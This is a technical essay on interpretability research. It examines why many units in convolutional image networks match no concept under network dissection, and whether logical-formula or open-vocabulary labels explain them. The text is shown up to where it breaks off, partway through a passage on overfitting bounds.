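# Compositional and open-vocabulary labels for neurons: do richer descriptions explain the units that a fixed concept list misses?

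## What it means for a unit to match no listed concept

Network dissection is a method for labelling the internal parts of an image-recognition network with words. It is part of interpretability research, which studies how trained neural networks work, and it applies to convolutional networks, the dominant design for image recognition through the 2010s. These networks process a picture through a stack of layers. Each layer slides small learned filters across the output of the layer below, and each filter produces a grid of numbers called an activation map, with high values where the filter's pattern appears in the picture and low values elsewhere. A filter and its map together make one unit, which many papers call a neuron. AlexNet, an influential network from 2012, has 256 units in its last convolutional layer, and the larger VGG-16 has 512.

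Some units in a neural network learn to detect recognisable things without being explicitly trained to, such as table lamps in a network that classifies scenes or bicycle wheels in one that classifies objects. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) automated the search for such units by comparing each unit with a fixed list of concepts and keeping the best match. For a large share of units, even the best match is poor. Later researchers got higher scores with richer labels, either logical combinations of the listed concepts or words from outside the list. It is hard to tell whether scores rose because the list lacked what the units detect or because a more flexible label fits almost any activations a little better.

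### From activation map to label

The method needs a set of images, called the probing dataset, in which the locations of many concepts are already marked. The list of those concepts is the concept dictionary. Bau and colleagues made both by merging five existing collections into Broden, the "broadly and densely labeled dataset". Broden has 60,000 images, according to *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020), and 1,197 concepts: 584 objects, 468 scenes, 234 parts, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. (The categories add up to more than the total, presumably because some concepts belong to more than one.) Most labels are pixel-level outlines, but scene and texture labels cover the whole image, and a program gave every pixel one of the eleven colour names. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg is labelled cat, leg and black.

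Broden has no label for "left", because Bau and colleagues dropped positional words. They also excluded 29 very general synonyms, such as "machine" for a car, and kept a label only if at least ten images had it. The number of sample images still varies widely, averaging 59,250 for a colour, 140 for a texture and 38 for a scene. Some later work uses only part of the list. Mu and Andreas (2020), who introduced the logical combinations in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, probed with ADE20K, a collection of scene photographs that supplies much of Broden. Their dictionary contains 1,105 scenes, objects, parts and colours, so it has no texture label for a unit that responds to a texture.

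To label a unit, the procedure runs every image through the network and records the unit's activation at every position. It sets the unit's threshold at the value that only 0.5% of those activations exceed. Activation maps are coarse (14 by 14 in the last layers of VGG-16), so the procedure enlarges each map to the size of the image by interpolation. The pixels where the enlarged map reaches the threshold form the activation mask. Since the threshold is a quantile, every unit gets a mask of about the same total size, even a unit whose activations are nearly all noise.

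The procedure then compares the mask with each concept in turn. The score is intersection over union (IoU), the pixels that the two share divided by the pixels in either:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_{x}|M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_{x}|M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

Here $M_k(x)$ is the activation mask of unit $k$ on image $x$, and $L_c(x)$ is the set of pixels that carry label $c$. The sums run over all images in the dataset that have at least one label of the same category as $c$, because some of the merged collections have no labels for some categories, such as textures.

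A toy dataset has two images of 100 pixels each. In image A, the unit's mask covers 6 pixels and trees cover 10, with 4 pixels in both, so the union has 12. In image B, the mask covers 2 pixels and trees cover 20, with no overlap, so the union has 22. The unit's score for "tree" is (4 + 0) / (12 + 22), or about 0.12. Image B also has 30 pixels of grass, which include both mask pixels, and image A has no grass. The score for "grass" is therefore (0 + 2) / (6 + 30), or about 0.06. The unit gets the label "tree" because that score is higher.

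Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector for a concept when its IoU with that concept exceeds 0.04. In the toy example, tree and grass both exceed this threshold, and the method keeps only the one with the higher IoU. A unit is unexplained if its highest IoU with any listed concept does not exceed 0.04.

An overlap of 4% is low partly because the mask is small. When the mask contains 0.5% of the pixels, a concept that fills an eighth of the picture can score at most 0.04, however closely the unit tracks it. Even the example detectors for which Bau and colleagues printed a score in 2017 range only from 0.048, for a sky unit in a network trained to colour greyscale pictures, to 0.293, for a train unit in ResNet-152. A unit with a low score can still be a decent detector. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) describe a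 VGG-16 unit with an IoU of 0.09 for "airplane". They applied a simple threshold to its peak activation on each picture in ImageNet, a separate collection of object photographs, to tell the two airplane classes from everything else. Balanced accuracy was 85.6%, compared with 50% for guessing, although the network had no airplane label in training.

### How many units pass

The main measure in the 2017 paper is the number of distinct concepts that a layer's units match, not the share of units with a match. That share can be calculated from the unit-by-unit results that MIT CSAIL, where the method originated, put online. In one listing, 99 of the 256 units in the layer conv5 score above the cut-off, and together they match 61 distinct concepts. The network is most likely the scene-classifying AlexNet whose training the 2017 paper follows. The other 157 units, about three in five, match no listed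 concept.

Two more listings look like snapshots of the same network at other points in training, since several unit numbers keep their labels. In one, MIT CSAIL counts 102 passing units and 64 concepts. In the other, apparently from very early in training, it counts 88 passing units but only 29 concepts, with ten units all matching grass. The number of concepts can therefore double while the share of explained units rises only from 34% to 40%, so a chart of distinct concepts is a poor guide to how many units lack a label.

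Comparisons between layers and networks still mostly use the number of distinct concepts matched. Colours and textures dominate the early layers of AlexNet, and more objects and parts appear in the last layer. ResNet-152 matches the most concepts, followed by VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, and networks trained to classify scenes match more than those trained to classify objects. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) add in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* that VGG comes first when the count is taken relative to the number of units in the layer.

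By 2020 Bau and colleagues had changed the mask to the top 1% of activations, replaced human outlines of the concepts with a segmentation model's, and expanded the dictionary to 1,825 entries. With these settings, the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 matched 93 concepts: 51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Two layers earlier, the units matched 28 objects, 25 parts, 9 materials and 8 colours. Bau and colleagues also dissected a network that generates pictures of kitchens. Its best layer had 19 object units, 41 part units, one material unit and six colour units, which, taken at face value, is 67 of 512.

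People can describe more units than these figures suggest. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014), online workers described what the image regions that most activate a unit had in common. Around 60% of the units on each layer met that paper's threshold for a usable description. In 2017, Bau and colleagues asked raters which of these descriptions were valid, had a second group of raters check the descriptions again, and had raters judge the labels from network dissection on the same units.

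| AlexNet layer | Units that people could describe | Human phrase accepted on re-rating | Dissection label accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 (59%) | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 (49%) | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 (64%) | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 (67%) | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 (76%) | 91% | 71% |

The conv5 row lists 194 units with a meaning that people could put into words, while 99 units pass the cut-off. If both counts are for the same network, at least 95 of the 194 units fall below the cut-off. Some of these already have an acceptable label, because raters accepted the dissection label for 71% of the 194 units, or about 138, which is about 39 more than the number that pass. The comparison is rough, since the two counts may come from different training runs, but it suggests that part of the unexplained set results from where the cut-off was set,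 and that those units need no new vocabulary.

Bau and colleagues defend the 0.04 cut-off by arguing that moving it changes how many units pass but leaves the ranking of networks stable. This is enough for ranking networks, but it helps much less in deciding which particular units are unexplained. All six conv5 units labelled "tree" in the 99-unit listing score between 0.04 and 0.06, so a cut-off of 0.07 would move them all into the unexplained set. Mu and Andreas report a mean best single-concept score of 0.059 over the 512 units of a ResNet-18's last convolutional layer, which is also close to the cut-off. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) still uses 0.04.

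A control in the 2017 work is evidence against the idea that, with over a thousand labels competing for each mask, some label will always pass the 0.04 threshold. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 conv5 units of AlexNet, so that each new "unit" was a weighted blend of all the old ones. A rotation loses no information. When Zhou and colleagues retrained the upper layers, the networks reached 51.7% accuracy on rotated activations and 51.9% on unrotated ones. But the rotation cut the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit by 80%, so single units are better aligned with the dictionary than arbitrary directions are. The remaining fifth gives some idea of how many concepts arbitrary directions can match.

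### Why a unit can stay unexplained

Bau and colleagues identified the most obvious cause, dictionary incompleteness. A unit that matches a concept missing from Broden will score badly. The conv1 row of the table is some evidence for this, since people could describe 57 of the 96 units there but accepted the dictionary's colours and textures for only 37% of those. Mu and Andreas give the example of a unit that seems to detect vertical rails, which Broden does not annotate. A missing concept does not always produce a low score, though. Another of their units passes with the label "bullring" at an IoU of 0.05, but it responds to many kinds of sports fields.

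Sometimes a unit matches no listed concept because describing it takes a combination of concepts that the list only includes separately. Mu and Andreas found a unit that fits "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" better than it fits water or river alone. The list includes all three concepts but provides no way to combine them.

A polysemantic unit, one that responds to several unrelated things, also scores poorly on every concept, because each concept covers only part of the unit's mask. The scores alone can't distinguish it from a unit that detects one broad concept. Bau and colleagues mention a GoogLeNet unit that activates on horses and dogs, and another that activates on white ellipsoids and jets. Horses and dogs have an obvious category in common. White ellipsoids and jets could be two separate things or one category of smooth, pale, elongated shapes, and overlap scores can't settle which.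 A concept can also be spread over many units, so that none of them tracks it well. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* uses learned directions, each a mixture of units, instead of single units. Of 512 such directions in a ResNet-18, 407 pass the 0.04 cut-off.

A unit could also match no listed concept because the method examines the wrong activations. The standard mask keeps only the top 0.5%, so it would miss a concept that the unit represents in a middle range. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2026) therefore defines an explanation for any range of activations, which a researcher can set by quantile or by clustering the values.

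Measurement error can also keep a unit from matching a listed concept. The segmentation model in the 2020 study has a mean IoU of 23.4% on objects and 28.8% on parts, so a unit that followed an object's true outline could still score far below 1 against the model's outline. Activations are noisy, and stretching a 14-by-14 grid over a photograph blurs the edges of the region where the unit fired. A unit may also detect a listed concept poorly, firing on things that only resemble it. The search for single labels tries every concept, so it always finds the best one. There are far too many formulas to try them all, and La Rosa and Gilpin show that when concepts overlap, 10–40% of the formulas from the usual approximate search are not the best available.

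A unit may also not track anything people have a concept for. It could be one step in a computation that makes sense only alongside other units, or it could be doing very little. In the 2020 study, units that mattered for recognizing at most one scene class had lower IoU scores than units that mattered for many. This is consistent with some unmatched units doing very little, but does not prove it.

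Mu and Andreas suggested three possible explanations for the behaviour their formulas did not capture: noisy activations, misclassification by the unit, and concepts absent from Broden. They did not say how much each contributes.

### Testing the causes with richer labels

Because these causes call for different remedies, enriching the descriptions and checking which units then rise above the cut-off can help show which cause is at work. Enrichment by combination joins entries from the old list with AND, OR and NOT. Enrichment by vocabulary keeps the labels simple but draws them from a larger set of words, with help from segmentation models, captioning models or CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image. If the main problem were an incomplete dictionary, new words should bring many units above the cut-off, and combinations of the old words should bring few.

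A higher score from a formula is not enough to tell why a unit matched no listed concept. The formula can raise the score by capturing a true combination of concepts or by listing the unrelated triggers of a polysemantic unit. It can also raise the score when the right concept is missing from the list. For example, the unit for vertical rails gets the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", which combines listed concepts for things that have rails.

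Joining concepts with OR can turn an unexplained unit into an explained one even when there is little to capture. Suppose that a unit's mask has 100 pixels in total and that two concepts, which never overlap, have 300 pixels each. Each concept shares 15 pixels with the mask. Either concept alone scores 15/385, or 0.039, and falls below the threshold. Joined by OR, they score 30/670, or 0.045, and the unit counts as explained. The score depends only on pixel counts, so with these counts it would be the same for related concepts, such as "tower OR chimney", as for unrelated ones, such as "tower OR teapot".

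A new word that fits a unit is better evidence that the original list lacked the right word if nothing else has changed, but usually something has. A longer list gives every unit more chances of a lucky match, which makes a cut-off of 0.04 easier to clear. Open-vocabulary methods also tend to replace human outlines with a model's. Between 2017 and 2020, network dissection's dictionary grew from 1,197 to 1,825 concepts, its mask doubled from 0.5% to 1% of activations, and a model took over the outlining. If a VGG-16 unit failed under the 2017 settings and passed under the 2020 ones, we couldn't tell whether the longer list was responsible.

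A unit that stays below the cut-off even with richer descriptions is also hard to interpret. It might track nothing nameable, but the new vocabulary might instead lack the right concept, as the old one did, or the segmentation model might be unable to outline it. The mask might also leave out the range of activations that carries the unit's meaning. When the labels are formulas, the search may have missed the best one.

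To separate these possibilities, an experimenter has to change one setting at a time and measure how well labels match units by chance. The rotation experiment is a good model for this baseline. If richer labels improve the match for randomly rotated units as much as for the real ones, the improvement is not evidence that the real units represented a concept missing from the list. Another safeguard is to score each label on images that were not used to choose it. The airplane unit passed a similar test when it picked out airliners and warplanes in a collection that had supplied neither its training images nor its label.

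## Searching for logical formulas that fit a unit

Mu and Andreas kept network dissection's activation mask and overlap score and changed only the allowed labels. A label can be a single listed concept or any logical formula made of listed concepts.

### Building and scoring a formula

The definition is recursive. Every concept in the dictionary is a formula, and joining two formulas with AND or OR, or putting NOT in front of one, gives another formula. If $\mathcal{L}(\mathcal{C})$ is the set of all formulas over the dictionary $\mathcal{C}$, the explanation of unit $n$ is the formula that overlaps most with its mask:

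$$\mathrm{Explain}(n)=\underset{L\in\mathcal{L}(\mathcal{C})}{\arg\max}\ \mathrm{IoU}(n,L)$$

A concept is a set of labelled pixels, so the operators act on pixels. OR selects the pixels that have either label, AND selects those that have both, and NOT selects those that lack the label. For "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", the procedure combines the pixels labelled water or river and removes any that are also labelled blue. It then compares the remaining pixels with the activation mask, as it would for a single concept. This formula has length 3 because it uses three concepts. At length 1, the method is the same as network dissection.

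The trouble is the number of formulas. With 1,105 concepts and three ways to attach each new one (OR, AND, and AND NOT), there are about 12 billion formulas of three different concepts, and more than 10<sup>34</sup> of ten. Mu and Andreas therefore use beam search, which carries a short list of candidates from one step to the next:

1. Score all 1,105 single concepts against the mask and keep the ten best.
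2. Attach every concept to each of those ten with each operator, which gives about 33,000 longer formulas. Score them and keep the ten best.
3. Repeat until the formulas reach the maximum length.

A search up to length 10 scores about 300,000 formulas, a negligible fraction of the total. The search is also greedy, so it discards a pair of concepts that scores poorly even if adding a third would have produced the best formula.

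For unit 106 of a ResNet-18, the best single concept is "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A three-concept formula raises the IoU to 0.12, and a ten-concept formula to 0.17. The ten-concept formula joins bullring, pitch, volleyball court, batter's box, baseball stadium, baseball field, tennis court and badminton court with OR, then excludes football field and railing. Mu and Andreas interpret the unit as a detector of sports fields, except football fields.

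AND NOT can only remove pixels that the formula already includes, so the exception, "NOT football field", matters only where a pixel also carries one of the other labels, such as pitch. The main finding doesn't depend on the exception. The dictionary already had words for the various fields and courts, and the formula combined them into a category.

### What longer formulas did for one layer

Mu and Andreas ran the search on all 512 units in the last convolutional layer of this ResNet-18, which had learned to classify scenes. Mean IoU rose 68%, from 0.059 for formulas of length 1 to 0.099 for formulas of length 10, and grew little after that. The fit is still loose, because a formula and a mask that cover the same number of pixels share only 18% of them at an IoU of 0.099.

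The mean score could rise because well-matched units got better matches while the units below 0.04 stayed there, so we can't use it to work out how many units remain unexplained. Mu and Andreas don't count the units above the cut-off for the whole layer, but their appendix lists scores for an unselected set, units 0 to 39. The mean single-concept score of these forty units is 0.055, close to the mean for the layer, so they don't look unusual.

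At length 1, 26 of the forty score above 0.04. At length 3, 38 do, and at length 10 it's the same 38. If the rest of the layer behaves similarly, three-concept formulas cut the unexplained share from about 35% to about 5% without adding a single word to the dictionary. Some examples, with the meaning that Mu and Andreas gave each unit:

| Unit | Apparent meaning | Best single concept | Best formula of length 3 | IoU at lengths 1, 3 and 10 |
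|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | screens | auditorium | auditorium OR indoor movie theater OR indoor proscenium theater | 0.094, 0.177, 0.230 |
| 22 | bridges, possibly over water | river | river OR bridge OR rope bridge | 0.035, 0.066, 0.080 |
| 14 | fences or horizontal lines | boxing ring | boxing ring OR corral OR indoor bleachers | 0.038, 0.061, 0.081 |
| 16 | gyms, windmills and other things | indoor ice skating rink | indoor ice skating rink OR indoor basketball court OR martial arts gym | 0.031, 0.064, 0.112 |
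| 32 | red things | red | fire station OR bullring OR boxing ring | 0.045, 0.058, 0.069 |
| 35 | water and other structures | beach | beach OR tent OR caravan | 0.019, 0.029, 0.039 |

The old words were enough to bring most of the failing units over the threshold, but this is only weak evidence against dictionary incompleteness, partly because a longer formula tends to score higher whether or not it has found a concept. Of the twelve units that crossed the threshold, Mu and Andreas describe two as detectors of things with related names (bridges for one, houses and decks for the other) and four as polysemantic. Five more seem to respond to a visual pattern that the words in the formula don't name: debris, horizontal lines, dome-like things, empty halls, and things on grass. The twelfth unit's formula is "pool table OR pillow OR swimming pool".

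Among the 26 units that passed from the start, at least 13 have formulas with related names. So in this small sample, most of the units that needed a formula to pass don't correspond to a clear category. For many of them, the formula seems to list places where something else occurs.

Unit 32 shows that a formula with a higher IoU can be less informative to a reader. Mu and Andreas interpret the unit as a detector of red things, and its best single label from the concept list is "red". When the search is allowed three concepts, it drops "red" and returns "fire station OR bullring OR boxing ring", which has a higher IoU.

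A longer formula helped explain unit 16. The three-concept formula lists an ice rink, a basketball court and a martial arts gym, which suggests that the unit detects indoor sports spaces. Only the ten-concept formula includes windmills, a hangar and a fire escape, which show that the unit is polysemantic.

### Meaningful and polysemantic units

To find out how common each kind is, Mu and Andreas inspected a random 128 of the 512 units by hand, along with their length-10 formulas. They judged 88 of them (69%) to have learned some meaningful combination of concepts. They judged the other 40 (31%) polysemantic. The 88 meaningful units fall into three kinds:

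- 50 detect a visual pattern, and the words in the formula are related in meaning, as with towers or bathrooms.
- 28 detect a visual pattern, but the words have no obvious relation.
- 10 detect a narrower version of a listed concept, with a formula of the form "this AND NOT that". The unit for water that isn't blue belongs here.

The people who devised the method made these judgements with the formulas in view, and a formula suggests what to look for in the pictures. Another pair of readers might well classify some units differently as "meaningful" or "polysemantic", but they are unlikely to reclassify nearly all 88.

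The 28 units in the second group matter most for the question of missing concepts. The standard example is a unit whose formula is "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". Mu and Andreas labeled it "vertical rails" after looking at the pictures, and no search over Broden's entries could return that label, however long the formula.

If the unit does detect vertical rails, the formula wrongly includes every pixel labelled as bus, even the wheels and roof. It also leaves out rails on anything that isn't a cradle, a bus or a fire escape. A rail detector should respond to a garden gate and ignore the bonnet of a bus, while the formula implies the reverse. Overlap on the original images can't show which description is right, because there is no mask for rails. Mu and Andreas did find that a cradle pasted into a street scene could change the network's prediction to "fire escape", which fits the idea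 that cradles and fire escapes share a feature.

I would call this the best single piece of evidence for an incomplete dictionary if it came with a direct test.

It tests this only by having people look at pictures, which leaves the number of such cases uncertain. The 28 units in the second group make up more than a fifth of the layer's 128, but not all of them lack a matching word in the dictionary. Unit 32, which detects red things, has the same kind of formula even though "red" was in the dictionary. The first group can also include units whose best description is missing from the dictionary. For example, "sports field" would have described unit 106 better than eight kinds of field and court.

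Longer formulas also make units look more distinct. At length 1, only 42% of the labels belong to a single unit, and fifteen units share the label "pool table". At length 3, 97% of the formulas are unique, and at length 10 all of them are. Mu and Andreas take this as a sign of specialisation, but the evidence is weak because, with billions of formulas to choose from, a small difference between two units' masks is enough to give them different best-fitting formulas. Three units have the formula "sink OR toilet OR bathtub" and two have "sink OR toilet OR countertop", but all five may have much the same function.

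Better evidence comes from the network's classification accuracy, which is measured without the masks. For each unit, Mu and Andreas measured how accurately the whole network classified the pictures on which that unit was active. Accuracy was higher for units with a higher IoU (a correlation of 0.31), and the correlation grew as the formulas got longer. There would be little reason to expect this growth if the longer formulas only fitted noise. Still, a correlation of 0.31 accounts for about a tenth of the variation in accuracy between units, and it doesn't show that any particular formula describes its unit correctly.

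### The same search on a language model

Mu and Andreas also applied the method to a network for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. Each input is a pair of sentences, and the concepts are simple facts about the pair, such as whether a given word or part of speech appears in the premise or how many words the sentences share. The mask contains every pair for which the unit's activation is above zero.

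Many units follow crude cues. One fires when the hypothesis contains "nobody", and its formula has an IoU of 0.465. In this network, the better a short formula describes a unit, the less accurate the network is when that unit is active (correlation −0.60). Mu and Andreas suggest that a unit that simple word rules can summarise is probably relying on a spurious cue.

Unit 473 has an even higher IoU, 0.586, and Mu and Andreas label it "unclear". Its formula requires the premise to contain a noun and the hypothesis to contain none of the words "sleeping", "alone" and "nobody", which is true of almost any pair of sentences. When a formula is true of nearly every input, its IoU is roughly the share of inputs on which the unit fires, so a unit that fires on more than half of the pairs gets a high score from a formula that is barely informative. The sports-field formula is far more informative,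 although its IoU is only 0.17. Scores can only be interpreted relative to the size of the mask, and the 0.04 cut-off for images is meaningless here.

### Operators beyond AND, OR and NOT

A unit may also score poorly because the formulas can't express how concepts relate, even if the dictionary has the right ones. Suppose a unit responds to chairs only when they stand beside a table. "Chair AND table" doesn't describe this unit because it matches only pixels that are both at once, and "chair OR table" doesn't because it also matches chairs with no table nearby.

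Mu and Andreas left relations such as ABOVE and BELOW to later work. La Rosa and Gilpin note that researchers have since extended the formulas to include the relative positions of concepts and hierarchies of concepts. A positional operator would let a formula describe the chair beside the table. A hierarchy could replace a long list of courts and pitches with the category that contains them.

Such operators make it harder to tell why a formula built from AND, OR and NOT doesn't fit a unit. The formula may lack a relation, which a bigger dictionary wouldn't supply. But every new operator multiplies the number of candidate formulas for the same mask, so a better score with more operators raises the same doubt as a better score with more concepts. The added operators still can't pick out vertical rails, because no arrangement of whole buses and whole cradles isolates the rails.

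### Did the search miss better formulas?

Beam search may also have missed a good formula that the dictionary and the three operators could express. Testing this requires knowing the best formula for certain, and La Rosa and Gilpin built an algorithm that finds it without scoring every candidate.

Their starting point is a different way of writing IoU. Let $N$ be the unit's mask, $I(L)$ the pixels that formula $L$ shares with it, and $E(L)$ the extra pixels that the formula covers outside it. Then

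$$\mathrm{IoU}(L)=\frac{|I(L)|}{|N|+|E(L)|}$$

Both counts are known exactly for single concepts, and they set limits on the counts for any combination. Suppose a mask has 100 pixels. Concept A shares 20 pixels with the mask and has 60 extra pixels, while concept B shares 15 and has 70 extra. Wherever those pixels lie, "A OR B" shares at least 20 (if B's shared pixels all fall within A's) and at most 35 (if none do), and it has between 70 and 130 extra pixels. Its IoU is therefore between 20/230, or 0.09, and 35/170, or 0.21. If some other formula is certain to reach 0.25, the algorithm can discard "A OR B" without computing its mask.

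La Rosa and Gilpin tighten these limits by separating pixels that carry one label from pixels that carry several. Two concepts can't share a pixel with only one label, so for those pixels the count for "A OR B" is exactly the sum of the counts for A and B, and only the pixels with several labels leave any uncertainty.

The algorithm avoids even more work by discarding whole families of formulas. For each partial formula, it calculates an upper bound on the score of any formula that extends it. With OR, for example, it assumes that the remaining places go to the concepts with the most mask pixels in each picture, and that these add no extras. The resulting bound is nearly always too high but never too low, so it is safe to discard formulas this way. If the bound is below a score that another candidate is guaranteed to reach, the algorithm drops every extension of that partial formula. It works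 through the rest from the highest upper bound down, first with quick estimates from totals over the dataset and then with tighter ones picture by picture, until no remaining formula could beat the best one found.

For a ResNet-18 unit and the full Broden dictionary, the algorithm estimated limits on the IoU of about 128 million formulas on average and computed the exact IoU of only 47. It took 96 minutes per unit, about as long as plain beam search. La Rosa and Gilpin estimate that trying every formula would take about 400 million hours. That figure looks too high. Their own counting rule gives about 15 billion formulas of up to three concepts, and at their assumed 0.005 seconds per formula, trying them all would take about 21,000 hours, or more than two years, for one unit.

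They then compared the guaranteed best formulas with the results of beam search in three networks, with a maximum length of 3 and a beam of five. Over all the units in the layer on which the two searches disagreed, the gain in IoU was small:

| Network | Beam results that were not optimal | Mean IoU, beam search | Mean IoU, optimal search |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 9% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
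| DenseNet-161 | 39% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

In later slides La Rosa and Gilpin add EfficientViT, a more recent design, with 26% of results not optimal.

The last two columns cover only the units with a different answer. Averaged over all units, the improvement is below 0.001 in each of the three networks, while going from one concept to ten raised the ResNet-18 mean by 0.040. So the search often misses the best formula, but this explains very little of the poor fit, at least for formulas of three concepts. The search has far more chances to go wrong with Mu and Andreas's ten-concept formulas, and no one has checked those against a guaranteed optimum.

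Small gains in IoU can still matter near the cut-off, and they can change how a unit is described. For one unit, beam search returned "(table OR sink) AND white", with an IoU of 0.036. The optimal formula, "(white AND table) OR sink", uses the same three concepts and scores 0.040, right at the cut-off. The first formula describes white tables and white sinks, while the second describes white tables and sinks of any colour. In most disagreements between beam search and the optimal formula, the concepts differ, often in formulas with AND or AND NOT.

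Beam search and the optimal search sometimes return different formulas with the same score. For one unit, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the unit responds to ball pits only outside dining rooms. The dataset can't confirm or refute this because it has no picture labelled both ball pit and dining room. It does have pictures of flowers in dining rooms. The optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which limits the exception to flowers, where there is evidence for it. The two formulas cover the same pixels in every image in the dataset, but they would differ on a new picture of a ball pit in a dining room.

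The guarantee is also hardest to obtain for units with an IoU below 0.04, which matter most here. Many formulas have similar, low scores for these units, so the limits rule out few of them and the search becomes much slower. La Rosa and Gilpin suggest running beam search first and looking for the optimum only on units that pass this threshold, since they see little interest in the best formula for a unit that nothing fits. That is sensible for labelling units, but it doesn't suit finding out why a unit has no label, because it leaves out the units for which we still need to distinguish a missed formula from a missing concept.

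## Why longer formulas score higher even without a new concept

Mu and Andreas got higher scores when they allowed longer formulas, but some of that rise would have appeared regardless of what the units detect. Searching over more formulas can only match or raise the best score. And when scores are as low as they are here, an extra concept can raise the IoU even if it is only loosely connected with the unit.

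### The best score cannot fall

Let $s_n$ be the highest IoU that any formula of up to $n$ concepts reaches for a given unit. Every formula of up to three concepts is also a formula of up to ten, so the longer search has all the shorter answers to choose from:

$$s_1\le s_2\le s_3\le\dots$$

This is as true of a unit whose activations are noise as of one that detects bridges. The same holds for a beam search if it keeps its earlier formulas as candidates. Even a search that had to fill every place in the formula could avoid lowering its score by adding AND NOT and a concept that never overlaps with the rest, as in "river AND NOT pillow". The optimal search by La Rosa and Gilpin scores such padded formulas zero to exclude them from the results.

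*Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units* (Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco, 2021) compared the best single label with the best three-concept formula for every unit in the last layer of four scene-classifying networks. The formula had the higher IoU for all but three of the 5,024 units. Because the score rose for nearly every unit, we can't tell from the increase which units needed a formula.

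With no limit on length, the score could in principle go very high. La Rosa and Gilpin note that the upper bound in their algorithm would then converge to 1 and so rule nothing out. The true score would stay lower, because a formula can't separate pixels that carry the same labels. If a unit fires only on the left half of an evenly painted wall, no formula can pick out that half. But a pixel in these datasets can have labels for scene, object, part and colour, and some combinations of the four will occur in only a few pictures. A long enough formula could list those pictures almost one by one. Its score would then depend on how finely people had labelled the dataset, and we would learn little about the unit from it.

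### When an extra concept raises the score

As before, a formula with $I$ matched pixels and $E$ false ones has an IoU of $I/(N+E)$, where $N$ is the size of the mask. Now join it by OR to a concept that doesn't overlap with it. The concept adds $i$ newly matched pixels and $e$ false ones, and the score rises when

$$\frac{I+i}{N+E+e}>\frac{I}{N+E}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad\frac{i}{e}>\mathrm{IoU}$$

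At an IoU of 0.06, adding a new concept raises the score if it contributes more than six matched pixels for every hundred false ones. The score can therefore rise even when the unit is inactive on 94% of the new concept's pixels.

For example, if a formula covers 1,200 pixels of a 10,000-pixel mask and 10,000 pixels outside it, its IoU is 1,200/20,000, or 0.060. Suppose a small object covers 500 pixels that the formula doesn't, and 50 of them lie in the mask. Alone, the object scores 50/10,450, or 0.005, far too low to count as a label. Adding it to the formula with OR still raises the formula's IoU to 1,250/20,450, or 0.061.

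The condition also explains the earlier example of two concepts that passed the cut-off only when joined by OR. When two non-overlapping concepts have the same number of matching pixels and the same number of misses, $i/e$ equals $I/E$, which is always larger than $I/(N+E)$, so joining them with OR raises the score.

For AND NOT the inequality is reversed. Cutting a region out of the formula raises the score when the ratio of matched to false pixels in that region is below the current IoU. In the example, the formula has twelve matched pixels per hundred false ones, so cutting a large region helps only if the unit fires there at less than half its usual rate. Small regions meet this condition much more easily, because they can do so by chance. The unit fires on about 11% of the formula's pixels, so if a small object overlaps with the formula in three pictures, there is about a 70% chance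 that the unit misses it in all three by luck. Removing the object then raises the score slightly. An exception late in a long formula, such as "NOT railing" in the sports-field formula, may therefore depend on only a few pictures.

The search still can't add just any concept. A unit's mask contains 0.5% of all pixels, so a concept unrelated to the unit would match about one pixel in 200. A match rate of 6% is twelve times that. To lift a score from 0.06 to 0.10 with OR, the added concepts must together have more than ten matched pixels for every hundred false ones, which is roughly one pixel in eleven, or 18 times the base rate. The rise in the mean that Mu and Andreas found, from 0.059 to 0.099, is about that size, so it can't come mostly from arbitrary additions.

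However, a concept can meet the threshold through a real correlation with a unit's activity without being what the unit detects, as "fire station" does for the unit that responds to red things. The same can happen with anything that tends to appear next to, contain or resemble what a unit actually detects.

Rare concepts can also enter a formula by chance. Suppose an object appears in only five pictures and is so small that the unit's active region either covers it or misses it. If the unit had no connection with the object, the region would have a 0.5% chance of covering it in each picture, or about a 2.5% chance of covering it at least once in the five. One hit is enough for a match rate of 20%, well above the threshold. Among a hundred such objects, two or three would qualify by chance. Each would add very little to the score because it has so few pixels, but it would look as important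 as the other words to someone reading the formula.

### Fifteen billion candidates

How much luck matters depends on how many formulas compete. With $n_o$ operators, a dictionary of $|C|$ concepts and no concept repeated, La Rosa and Gilpin count the formulas of up to $n$ concepts as

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} n_o^{\,k-1}\prod_{j=0}^{k-1}(|C|-j)$$

One version of Broden has 1,198 concepts. With the usual three operators, this gives 1,198 single labels, 4.3 million pairs and 15.4 billion formulas of three concepts. Some of these are duplicates, since "sink OR toilet" selects the same pixels as "toilet OR sink", but there are still millions of formulas for each single-concept label.

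The usual name for the danger is overfitting. A model with many adjustable parts can fit the quirks of its training data and then do worse on new data. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat labelling a unit as machine learning in reverse. In training, one searches for a network that fits a human concept, and in labelling, for a concept that fits part of a network. The theory of how well a trained model generalises then applies to labels too. They prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the score of every candidate on the probing dataset lies within a certain margin of its true score, meaning its score over all images of the same kind. For IoU the margin is

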